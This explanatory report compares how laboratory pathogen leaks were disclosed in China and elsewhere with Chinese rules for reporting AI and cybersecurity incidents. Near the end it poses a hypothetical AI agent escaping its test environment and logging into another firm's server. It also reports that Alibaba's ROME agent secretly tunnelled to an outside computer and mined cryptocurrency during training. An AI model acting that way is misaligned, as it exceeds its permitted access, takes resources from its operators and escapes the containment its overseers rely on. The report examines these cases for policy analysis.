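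The public learned of the case three months after the sample was taken and 51 days after the vet died. The disclosure was official, because China CDC publishes the journal, but it was written for specialists. The delay probably put few people at risk, since the virus has passed from one person to another only once on record and the vet's close contacts tested negative. Staff at other primate laboratories had more reason to want the news in April, because a colleague with a fever and a recent monkey bite needs treatment quickly.

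Anonymity in such articles is normal medical practice. *Macacine alphaherpesvirus 1 (B Virus) Infection in Humans, Japan, 2019* (Yamada, Katano and colleagues, 2024) describes two people with B virus who had worked at one company's macaque facility, and withholds details of the patients and the workplace for privacy. One of them had been in hospital in 2014 with a fever and neurological symptoms, and a brain biopsy found no microbe. Nobody tested that tissue for B virus until a colleague fell ill in 2019. Detection therefore took about five years, and a stricter duty to report would not have shortened the delay, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

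### Whether delay is peculiar to China

The table compares these incidents with five from elsewhere. The starting points differ because the published accounts do not always give the date someone recognised the infection.

| Incident | Starting point | First known public account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Agricultural University | First positive test, 14 March 2011 | Newspaper, 3 September 2011 | 173 days |
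| Tianzhu county, Gansu | End of vaccination campaign, December 2016 | Journal article, 2018 | Over a year |
| Chongqing company | Report to the city's disease control centre, 16 December 2020 | Journal article, 26 October 2022 | 679 days |
| Monkey B virus, Beijing | Sample taken, 17 April 2021 | Journal article, 17 July 2021 | 91 days |
| SARS, Singapore | Infection, August 2003 | Health ministry, September 2003 at the latest | Weeks |
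| SARS, Taipei | Infection, December 2003 | WHO notice, 17 December 2003 at the latest | 16 days at most |
| *Brucella*, Texas A&M University | Diagnosis, April 2006 | Campaign group, April 2007 | About a year |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright | Escape, 13 to 26 July 2007 | British government, 3 August 2007 | 8 to 21 days |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk | Release, early April 1979 | Magazine, November 1979; official admission, 1992 | 7 months; 13 years |

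The student infected in Singapore was working on West Nile virus, but his samples had been contaminated with SARS virus, according to Dhawan and colleagues. The authorities put 25 of his contacts in home quarantine, and none of them caught SARS. In Taipei, a military scientist found a leaking waste bag. He was about to travel, so he cleaned up the spill hastily without proper protection, and then flew to a conference in Singapore. WHO's investigators found that his institute had no procedure for reporting incidents, so the spill came to official attention only after he fell ill.

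The Texas infection is the most useful foreign comparison because it involved brucellosis at a public university. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M caught *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria, and a doctor diagnosed her in April. Federal rules required the university to report the infection immediately to the CDC, the US health agency. The university reported it a year later, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, demanded its records under the state's open-records law. The CDC then suspended the university's research on the most dangerous microbes.

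An American university thus took about twice as long as the Chinese one to disclose the same disease. The public learned of all three SARS incidents, in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, within weeks of doctors recognising them. In this small set of cases, the disease predicts the delay better than the country does. But all three SARS incidents happened within nine months of each other and soon after a frightening epidemic. Health officials everywhere were looking for that virus then, so a SARS leak in 2015 might have taken longer to announce.

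Pirbright fits the pattern less well, because the British government announced the outbreak quickly even though foot-and-mouth disease barely affects people. The virus came from a site in Surrey that a public research institute shared with the vaccine manufacturer Merial. It leaked through a damaged waste pipe, and mud probably carried it to nearby farms, where cattle fell ill. Dhawan and colleagues point out that countries must notify the world animal health body within 24 hours of confirming the disease, or risk an immediate ban on their exports. For human outbreaks the international limit is 48 hours, with no real penalty for missing it. Britain may therefore have disclosed the outbreak quickly as much to protect its trade as out of openness. The cattle also belonged to farmers who had no reason to protect the laboratory.

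Pirbright's problems became public much later than they should have. People at the site had known about the damaged drains, but nobody repaired them until the virus had escaped. The British authorities published an initial report on the site in August, before they knew how the virus had got out. Newspapers reported on 7 September that investigators blamed the drains. The institute and the company at the site continued to blame each other. In Lanzhou, officials said nothing about the plant until the experts had reached a conclusion. Pirbright shows that a government can name a suspected site early and explain that the cause is still uncertain.

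The clearest case of concealment is the anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Workers at a military plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. By the Soviet count, 66 people died. Senior officers at the plant knew, but according to Dhawan and colleagues, the city and the defence ministry in Moscow did not, so internal reporting failed too. The secret police reportedly destroyed most hospital records. The first official statement came 14 months after the leak, in June 1980, when officials told residents that contaminated meat was to blame. Because that statement was false, it would be misleading to count 14 months as the delay in disclosure. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened.

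Democracies also kept secrets at that time and earlier. The Cutter polio vaccine was released in mid-April 1955 and publicly withdrawn on 27 April. Vaccine from a second American company, Wyeth Laboratories, caused 37 cases of polio. Dhawan and colleagues write that the report on those cases was kept confidential, even from public health authorities.

Delays in disclosure also happen outside China. In Texas, however, outsiders used a legal right to see an organisation's records, which did not happen in any of the Chinese incidents. News of those incidents came from officials, journalists or scientific articles, and so depended on someone with inside knowledge choosing to share it.

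### The study of seven leaks

Dhawan and colleagues looked for such patterns more systematically. They chose seven leaks from their list of 70 and searched four databases, news reports and government documents for everything published about them. The seven were the Cutter vaccine, an influenza virus that reappeared in 1977, Sverdlovsk, the 1995 epidemic in Venezuela and Colombia, the SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004, Pirbright and Lanzhou. The researchers sorted the outbreaks' unusual features into themes and counted 33 indicators. Nineteen were biological or epidemiological, such as a strain that no longer circulates in nature, and 14 concerned institutions and governments. Each outbreak showed between 13 and 19 of the 33 indicators. One of the seven recurring themes was delayed government action and communication to the public.

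That finding agrees with the cases above, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dhawan and colleagues picked outbreaks whose spread, genetics and official response researchers had already analysed. Researchers rarely study a leak in that much detail if the laboratory reports it the same day and it infects nobody, or if an organisation hides it successfully. The seven outbreaks are a tenth of the list and are probably unusually dramatic. The abstract also describes all 70 as outbreaks in the wider public, but the text reports community cases in only 56.

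The study also has no comparison group. To show that delay distinguishes laboratory leaks, the researchers would have needed to look for it in natural outbreaks too. Kluberg and colleagues found that the public often hears about those late as well. The indicator records only whether a delay occurred, so the study doesn't show how many days are typical. Its case histories vary a great deal, and in one of them, Colombia's health ministry set up timely surveillance in 1995.

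Two of the seven may not be suitable cases, although the study describes them as confirmed. The 1977 influenza virus closely resembled strains from around 1950, as if it had been kept in a freezer, but Dhawan and colleagues name no laboratory that released it. They report that China informed WHO in May 1978, a year after the virus appeared in the country's north-east. This was a delay in reporting influenza, but it was a delay in disclosing a leak only if someone knew there had been one. The 1995 epidemic is also doubtful, because the specialists who proposed its laboratory origin later reconsidered.

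The researchers apply the same indicators to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, but stress that a match does not establish the virus's origin, which remains disputed. WHO's scientific advisory group found in 2025 that the available evidence best supports spread from animals to people, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident because it had not received all the information it requested. No direct evidence supports an accident, and nobody has identified the animal that would have passed the virus on. COVID-19 therefore can't be counted as a leak or used to measure how long disclosure takes.

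### Infections that nobody reports

There is no reliable worldwide figure for the share of laboratory infections that go unreported, because the total number of infections is unknown. Blood tests of whole workforces give a partial answer for brucellosis. Vives-Soto and colleagues review a study of Argentine vaccine plants in which 21 of 30 employees had an active infection, and only five of the 21 remembered an accident. A system that relied on staff to report accidents would have missed the other 16 infections, even if everyone had been honest.

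At a veterinary products factory in Gerona, Spain, a ventilation failure in the 1980s gave 28 of 164 workers acute brucellosis. Researchers who examined the staff found another 20 with the chronic form. The disease was not especially common in that province, so some of those 20 had probably caught it at work earlier, when there was no known outbreak.

Vets also describe many more accidents when researchers ask them than a register would suggest. In Canada in the 1960s, 46 per cent of vets who vaccinated cattle said they had accidentally injected themselves at least once, and nearly half of these had become moderately or severely ill. In Brazil, 108 of 329 vets recalled an accidental exposure to a vaccine strain. Researchers using a voluntary US register found only 26 exposed vets for 1998 to 2002, and suspected that it missed many needle injuries. These figures come from different countries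 and involve different vaccines, and vets do not work in laboratories, so the figures can't be used to calculate a reporting rate.

*A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* found just 11 published infections in Chinese hospital laboratories between 2006 and 2016. According to the paper, China has no continuous surveillance of brucellosis among staff in hospitals, universities and factories. New York City alone recorded more than 80 workplace exposures from 2000 to 2014, though most people who are exposed do not fall ill. Nine of the 11 Chinese infections were in the south, where brucellosis is uncommon. The researchers attribute this to southern laboratories' inexperience with the bacterium. Another possible reason is that doctors in the north, where the disease is widespread, see little point in publishing individual cases.

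Missing cases affect any estimate of how long disclosure takes. Suppose that ten leaks happen and four become public, after 1, 3, 5 and 14 months. The median delay for those four is four months, but the chance that a leak becomes public within four months is 0.2, not 0.5. It is the share of leaks that ever become public (0.4) multiplied by the share of those that do so within four months (0.5). The median excludes the other six leaks. If they all came out after ten years, the median for all ten would be ten years, and if they never came out, the ten would have no median delay.

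The same effect can make a more open country look slower to disclose leaks. Suppose a second country has the same ten leaks and a strong open-records law, which reveals four more of them, each after two years. Its median delay is 19 months instead of 4, although its public knows of about twice as many leaks. Texas A&M is in the table because somebody could demand the university's records. Without the article by Zhou and colleagues, Chongqing would be missing from the table, and the Chinese delays would look shorter.

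Recent years are especially hard to judge, because a leak from 2024 that takes thirteen years to become public will not appear on any list until 2037. A researcher who relied on Soviet official statements in 1990 would have attributed the Sverdlovsk outbreak to bad meat rather than a leak.

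## What Chinese law requires pathogen laboratories and AI developers to report

Since 12 November 2004, Chinese laboratories have had to tell the authorities within two hours if a dangerous microbe escapes. A rule in force since 1 November 2025 gives most Chinese AI companies four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Both kinds of report go to officials, who then decide what to tell the public.

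The table gives short answers to five questions about each set of rules. Several of the answers are less clear when applied to a real case.

| Question | Laboratory regulation (2004) | Cybersecurity incident measures (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | The escape of a highly pathogenic microbe, or a confirmed laboratory-acquired infection with one | Harm to networks, systems or data above certain thresholds |
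| Who must report? | The institution that runs the laboratory, and any hospital that treats an infected person | The organisation that owns or manages the network or provides services through it |
| To whom? | The institution's superior body and the county health or veterinary authority | For most companies, the provincial internet regulator |
| How fast? | 2 hours | 1, 2 or 4 hours |
| Who may tell the public? | No rule | No rule |

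### The laboratory regulation

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its regulation on laboratory biosafety, *病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例* (2004), four months after the health ministry published its findings on the Beijing SARS outbreak. The regulation does not mention the outbreak, but several of its articles deal with failures that had occurred at the virology institute.

| What went wrong in Beijing | Rule since November 2004 |
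|---|---|
| A department director approved the inactivation method himself | A national expert committee must review new methods for work with highly pathogenic microbes (Article 29) |
| Staff worked alone in the level 3 laboratory | At least two people must work together (Article 35) |
| Nobody reported that two researchers had fevers | The head of the laboratory must report symptoms that could come from its work, and send someone with the patient to hospital (Article 43) |
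| Doctors at several hospitals missed SARS | Laboratory staff must tell their doctors which microbes they have recently handled (Article 43) |

The reporting duties apply to "highly pathogenic" microbes, which Article 7 defines as those that cause serious or very serious disease and those that China has never found or has declared eradicated. Each institution must appoint a person or office to control laboratory infections. Workers who notice a leak must report it to that person or office, and laboratory heads must report suspicious symptoms among their staff. The person or office then investigates. If the investigation confirms a leak or an infection, the institution must tell its superior body and the county's health or veterinary authority within two hours.

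Under Article 17, the county authority has another two hours to inform the county government, and it must inform the national ministry at the same time. The ministry should therefore receive the report four hours after the laboratory confirms the leak, at the latest. A slower route runs through the county, city and provincial governments. The county and city each have two hours to pass the report on and the province has one, so it can take up to nine hours to reach the ministry this way.

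Hospitals provide a separate reporting route, which matters because they have no reason to protect the laboratory. A hospital that finds a patient with a highly pathogenic infection from a laboratory must tell its county authority within two hours, and that authority then has two hours to tell the county where the laboratory is. In 2004, a hospital reported the positive test in Beijing.

The two-hour deadline does little to shorten the detection delay, which made up nearly all of the wait in Beijing. Articles 43 to 45 require an investigation but set no time limit for it, and the two hours start only once the office has confirmed the leak. An institution can therefore investigate for weeks without missing a deadline.

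A laboratory head who fails to report a leak receives a warning and an order to correct the failure. The head is dismissed only if the disease spreads or causes other serious consequences, and prosecuted only if the conduct amounts to a crime. Someone who conceals a leak that turns out to be harmless therefore risks little more than a warning, even if they could not have known it would be harmless. The regulation also has no clause reducing the penalty for people who report promptly.

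The State Council has revised the regulation three times. The 2018 amendments mainly removed a separate certificate for work with highly pathogenic microbes and left the reporting duties unchanged, according to Sun Yat-sen University's copy. A notice from Shandong province's health commission (2025) refers to a third revision in 2024. The article numbers and deadlines given here come from the original text.

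### Applying the regulation to the earlier cases

Article 43 would probably have covered the two researchers who fell ill in Beijing in February 2004. It requires the head of a laboratory to report symptoms related to the laboratory's work with highly pathogenic microbes. But the staff believed that their SARS samples were inactivated, so the head could have argued that the laboratory did no such work.

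The Harbin outbreak came six years after the regulation. Article 2 covers teaching as well as research, and *Brucella* from infected goats fits the definition of a highly pathogenic microbe. Once the doctors understood that their patients had caught the infection in a class, the two-hour rule for hospitals should have applied. Local health officials may have known about the outbreak long before the university's press conference in September 2011. If they did, they did not violate this regulation by keeping it from the public.

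It is harder to tell whether the rules cover the Lanzhou leak, because the bacteria came from a factory. Article 2 defines the covered activities as research, teaching, testing, diagnosis "and so on" (等), without naming vaccine production. The omission could mean that production workshops are excluded, but "and so on" could also be read to include them. It is also uncertain whether a weakened vaccine strain counts as highly pathogenic, which depends on lists that the ministries draw up under Article 8.

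The same two doubts apply to the Chongqing vaccine company, and there is a third. The duty to report under Article 43 begins when symptoms appear, and none of the company's 61 seropositive employees had any. The company may therefore have collected positive tests for years without this regulation ever requiring it to report them. That would explain its silence at least as well as concealment does.

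The regulation therefore fits a research laboratory where somebody falls ill. It fits poorly with the largest Chinese leak of recent years.

### The Biosecurity Law and the infectious diseases law

Two later laws close part of the gap. One, the Biosecurity Law, took effect on 15 April 2021. Its Article 50 requires laboratories to report leaks of highly pathogenic microbes but defers to existing state rules for the details, so in practice the two-hour deadline still applies. Article 29 requires medical institutions to report infectious diseases and unexplained clusters of illness promptly, whether or not a laboratory is involved. It also forbids anyone to conceal or delay such a report, or to tell someone else to do so. A manager at a vaccine factory who told the company doctor to keep quiet about sick workers would break this rule even if the factory were not a laboratory.

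The revised Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases took effect on 1 September 2025. It gives hospitals and disease control centres two hours to report the most dangerous diseases, new or unexplained ones, and outbreaks of any listed disease. They have 24 hours to report a single case of a less dangerous disease such as brucellosis. Lower-ranking rules already set these limits, but they now have the force of a statute. The law also bars punishment of people who report a suspected outbreak in good faith and turn out to be wrong. This should help a junior doctor report an odd blood test when a senior colleague would rather wait.

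Reporting under both laws still depends on a diagnosis, or at least a suspicion, so it could have missed many of the seropositive people in Lanzhou, whose doctors never diagnosed brucellosis.

The laws also determine who may inform the public. Under Article 17 of the Biosecurity Law, the national bodies that coordinate biosecurity publish information on major incidents, while ministries and local governments publish the rest within their own powers. The law gives the institution that had the accident no role in publishing this information. The infectious disease law in force in 2019 put the national health ministry in charge of announcing outbreaks and let it authorise provinces to announce their own. Zhou Xianwang, the mayor of Wuhan, told state television in January 2020 that a local government could disclose information about COVID-19 only after authorisation. The rule did not stop every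 local announcement, since city officials in Lanzhou had announced infections a month earlier.

The 2025 version moves this power to local disease control departments, which must publish the name of the disease, how far it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed, suspected and fatal cases when an outbreak occurs. This is the closest Chinese law comes to requiring public disclosure after a laboratory leak. If officials follow it, an outbreak like Beijing's should quickly become public locally. It is less helpful for an outbreak like Lanzhou's, because people who test positive for antibodies but have no diagnosis are neither confirmed nor suspected cases. A city could therefore publish every required figure and still leave out thousands of people. The law also sets no deadline in hours or days for the announcement.

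### Cybersecurity incidents

China has no law that specifically requires AI companies to report accidents with their models. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the American and Chinese governments would both first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. For now, the closest Chinese equivalent is the law on computer networks.

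The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published the current measures in September 2025 (English text in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*). They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes every AI company in the country. The measures set out how to fulfil duties that come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. They create no new substantive duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

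The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes an incident as an event that "causes harm to networks, information systems, or the data" in them and has a negative effect on the nation, society or the economy. The possible causes include human error, attacks, software faults and natural disasters. Unintended behavior by an AI agent is not listed, but it could count as a software fault, and if the agent broke into a computer, the owner would call it an attack.

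The measures grade incidents in four levels and require a report for the top three. Translators use different names for the levels, and the lowest reportable one is "relatively large" in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and "major" in the CBL text. The table compares this level with the most serious one, using figures for the latter from Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

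| Type of harm | Lowest level that must be reported | Most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| Government websites unavailable | Over 2 hours, city level or above | 24 hours or more, provincial level or above |
| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | Over 10 minutes | Over 6 hours |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure stop | Over 30 minutes | 24 hours or more |
| Daily life disrupted | Over 30% of a city's population | Over 50% of a province's population |
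| Personal data leaked | 1 million people | 100 million people |

Critical infrastructure here means the computer systems behind services such as power, transport and finance. An incident also reaches the lowest reportable level if it causes a direct loss of 5 million yuan or involves the theft of important data that threatens national security or social stability. Each level ends with a general clause for other threats of similar gravity. Apart from that clause, the thresholds measure damage to people, services, data or money, not how an AI system behaved.

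The deadline depends on who runs the network.

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The cybersecurity agency responsible and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace agency | 4 hours |

A frontier AI company would normally have four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial agency, unless the state has designated some of its systems as critical infrastructure. The provincial agency then has one hour to tell the national agency, which could therefore learn of the incident five hours after the company does. This is close to the timetable for reporting a laboratory leak.

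The first report must describe the systems affected, the time and place, the harm so far, the likely causes and the planned response. A company that can't yet explain the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a full analysis, including who was responsible and what it has learned. The 2004 regulation does not require an equivalent analysis from laboratories. The companies' final reports would be very useful to other AI companies, but they go to the authorities, and the measures do not require anyone to publish them.

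Under Section 10, companies and managers face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report leads to significant harm. Section 11 reduces or waives the penalty for those who took proper precautions, reported as required and limited the damage. Managers therefore have something to gain by reporting, which the head of a laboratory in 2004 did not.

Under the measures, security contractors must also tell their clients about incidents they discover, and the regulator encourages the public to report serious ones through its hotline, 12387. An engineer at an AI company could use the hotline, but the call would still be an internal report to the regulator.

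In an official question-and-answer text that Huanqiu reprinted, the regulator argued that prompt reports help to stop the damage from growing and prevent "adverse social effects". It added that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India also have mandatory reporting. The phrase "adverse social effects" is ambiguous, because it could cover embarrassing news as well as the effects of a power cut. Officials who want to prevent embarrassing news have a reason not to publish what companies tell them.

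### The Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and official guidance

These measures are based on a duty in the Cybersecurity Law, which Beijing's police quote in a table of penalties as Article 25 of the version in force until the end of 2025. When an incident endangers network security, the operator must immediately start its emergency plan, take remedial action, and report to the authorities "in accordance with the rules". The 2025 measures are now those rules, so the law adds little for incidents below the measures' thresholds.

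The penalty for a breach depends on which version of the law applies. Under the old version, an ordinary company that broke the duty without causing harm could expect a warning. If it ignored an order to improve, or if serious harm followed, it faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the responsible manager faced a fine of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. These fines are trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

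China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide for Japanese firms by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The maximum fine rose to 10 million yuan, for failures that disable the main functions of critical infrastructure, and a company can now be fined even if it has not ignored an order. The amended law also mentions AI for the first time. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is a statement of policy and does not require companies to report anything.

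Another article of the law requires anyone who publishes information about security flaws, attacks or intrusions to follow state rules on such publication. A company that wanted to describe how its agent had broken into somebody else's computer would first have to check whether it was allowed to. The aim is reasonable, because a detailed account could help criminals repeat the attack. But the article gives a cautious legal department a good argument against publishing anything, and no rule supports publication as clearly.

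Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that finds illegal content in its service must stop producing it, retrain or adjust the model, and inform the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. Article 2 excludes companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so the measures do not cover a model still in training.

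Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published under the regulator's direction in September 2025, discusses the risk that people could lose control of an AI system. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also published a guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services. But both documents are voluntary, and the guide covers services, while an internal AI failure may happen months before a service exists.

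### An agent that leaves its training environment

In a hypothetical case, a company in Hangzhou is training an AI agent to find weaknesses in software. One night the agent gets out of its test environment and logs in to a server at a logistics firm in Wuhan. It steals no personal data and interrupts no service. The company's engineers find the login in their records the next morning and shut the agent down.

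| Rule | Must the AI company report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident measures | Probably not | The incident reaches none of the numerical thresholds |
| Cybersecurity Law | Probably not | Its duty to report follows the measures |
| Duty to report suspected crimes | Unclear | Nobody intended the break-in |
| Generative AI measures | No | The agent is in training and not a public service |
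| Industry ministry's data security plan | Unclear | It depends on what the agent read and whether this did harm |
| Official guidance on AI emergencies | No | It is voluntary |

The incident measures leave at least three points open, including whether any harm occurred. The logistics firm now has to check its server, change its passwords and perhaps pay a consultant, and a lawyer could call that harm to an information system. It would be harder to show a negative effect on the nation, society or the economy.

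The general clause for other serious threats could still apply. An official might well consider an agent that breaks into other people's computers a serious threat, even if it did no damage. But the company grades the incident itself before anyone else knows about it, and its managers have four hours to decide. Since the incident meets none of the numerical thresholds and they have good reasons to hope it is minor, most would probably grade it as ordinary and not report it.

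It is also unclear which of the two companies would have to report. According to the regulator's explanation, an operator reports when it has an incident. Any damaged network belongs to the logistics firm, while the AI company's own network worked normally except that it failed to contain the agent. The measures were written for organisations that suffer an attack, and a company that discovers it has carried one out is an unusual case. The logistics firm could report the login, but only if it notices it. Hospitals play a similar part in laboratory leaks, but an infection is easier to notice because a patient with a fever usually knows that something is wrong.

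Section 4 of the measures also requires operators to report possible crimes to the police immediately. Breaking into a computer used for government, defence or advanced science is a crime in China even if the intruder takes nothing. For other computers, the prosecutor must also show that the intruder obtained data or took control of the machine, and that the case was serious. The case of the server in Wuhan probably doesn't meet this test. The offence requires intent even for a government server, and it's doubtful whether a company can intend something that surprised its own engineers. The duty to report crimes also may not apply to smaller incidents, because it appears in a section on incidents that have reached a reportable level.

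The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents applies when somebody alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses data, if this harms national security, the public interest or the rights of a person or organisation. It is not limited to personal data. If the agent only logged in, it did none of these things. If it copied the logistics firm's delivery plans, it obtained data without permission and arguably harmed the firm's rights. But the plan sorts incidents into four levels of severity, and the theft of a few files would be in the lowest.

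Small changes to the story would remove most of the doubt. If the agent had stopped the main functions of a city's power control system for 40 minutes, the incident would have passed the 30-minute threshold, and the power company would have had one hour to report it. If the agent had copied the records of two million customers, the incident would have passed the threshold for personal data. If the server had been in Singapore, the firm there would have had no duty under Chinese rules, and the effect on China's society and economy would have been even harder to show.

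A laboratory in the same position would have to report. Article 33 applies to the escape itself, so an institution has two hours after confirming a leak of a highly pathogenic microbe to tell the authorities, even if nobody is infected. The AI rules apply only after enough damage has occurred, which is a weakness if the purpose is to learn from near misses. An agent that escapes without doing harm shows the same containment fault as one that escapes and shuts down a hospital, and a regulator would prefer to learn of the fault from the harmless escape.

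The higher threshold can be justified for network intrusions, because failed and trivial ones happen constantly and an agency that received a report of each would soon stop reading them. Escapes of dangerous microbes are rare enough for a ministry to look at every one. Escapes of AI agents from their test environments should also be rare, at least for now, so a rule could require developers to report them without covering every stolen password.

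### Notifying WHO and warning Washington

China must also report some accidents abroad. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds China and nearly every other country, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency. Governments must notify WHO of every case of SARS, smallpox, polio from wild virus and new types of human influenza. For other diseases, they must notify WHO if at least two of four conditions are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it is likely to spread abroad, and it is likely to cause restrictions on travel or trade.

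This version of the treaty took effect in 2007. The one in force in 2004 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the Chinese ministry had no treaty duty to tell WHO about SARS on 22 April of that year, but it did so within a day. The newer version applied to the Lanzhou leak, but whether it required China to notify WHO is debatable. A cloud of *Brucella* from a vaccine factory was certainly unusual, but whether its impact was serious depended on how many people were infected. Officials did not yet know that number in December 2019, and the city did not publish a count that included residents until September 2020.

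WHO may collect information about an outbreak from journalists, doctors and other countries without waiting for the government to report it. If WHO asks the government to confirm the information, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO can't fine a government that fails to answer, but a ministry that considers concealing an outbreak has to expect WHO to ask about it.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. As a first step, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical except that the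 American one uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Each promises a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The idea of an emergency line for AI was three years old by then. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces it to a meeting in Woodside, California, where Xi seemed serious about it. Four people who attended follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, believed that China saw any American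 proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency line returned only in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

Neither government has said publicly which incidents the channel covers. After the announcement, the Greek news site InfoCom (2026) noted that the channel had no start date and that the two sides had not specified what information they would share. American experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an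 accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

If the Hangzhou agent's server had been in Chicago, Chan's version would not call for Beijing to warn Washington, but Triolo's would, even though the company probably had no duty to tell Beijing what had happened. The Chinese government can pass on only what it knows, so he thought domestic reporting duties had to come first.

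Two months later, in a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public statement explaining who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

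Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent singled out an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has announced that the incident channel has opened, and there is no public sign of its use. Its first use might not be visible, since the published terms do not require either government to tell anyone else about a warning it sends or receives.

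## How failures inside AI companies have come to light

In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company behind the Qwen models, reported that an AI agent had misbehaved while they were training it. No Chinese law required them to tell the public. The account takes up about a page of *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report on how they built the agent, ROME, which writes software and carries out other tasks on a computer.

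### The ROME agent

A firewall managed by Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of security violations on the servers where ROME was in training. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their own logs, they found that the traffic coincided with ROME running code. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

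The firewall raised the alarm about a problem that had not appeared in the team's data on the training. Similarly, hospitals recognised SARS in 2004 before the virology institute in Beijing did. But those hospitals answered to health authorities, whereas Alibaba Cloud belongs to the same group as the researchers' other backers, so its alert could stay inside the company.

The researchers don't say when the first alert came or when they discovered that ROME had caused it, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to detect the mining or to disclose it. They also don't say how long the mining lasted or what it cost. They mention no report to an authority, but the events may have happened before the reporting measures of November 2025 took effect.

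The disclosure was also easy to miss. It appears on page 15, in a section about training data, and the report's abstract doesn't mention it, though it does say that ROME is already in commercial use. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* notes that the team first published the report in December and revised it in January. The story became widely known only with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) on 7 March, between 66 and 96 days after the first version. Like the journal article on the Chongqing vaccine company, the report was public from the start but written for specialists.

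The OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects incidents from the press, has an entry on the case titled *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). Software wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor as its official view, so the entry is not a substitute for a regulator's assessment.

The team had a professional reason to publish. The incident led it to sort unsafe behaviour into categories, write training tasks with hidden hazards, and train ROME to complete them safely. Including the incident made that part of the report much more interesting. ROME was also a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), according to The Block, and not Alibaba's flagship. A company might be less willing to disclose a similar incident in a model it relies on for revenue.

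### What other Chinese developers have published

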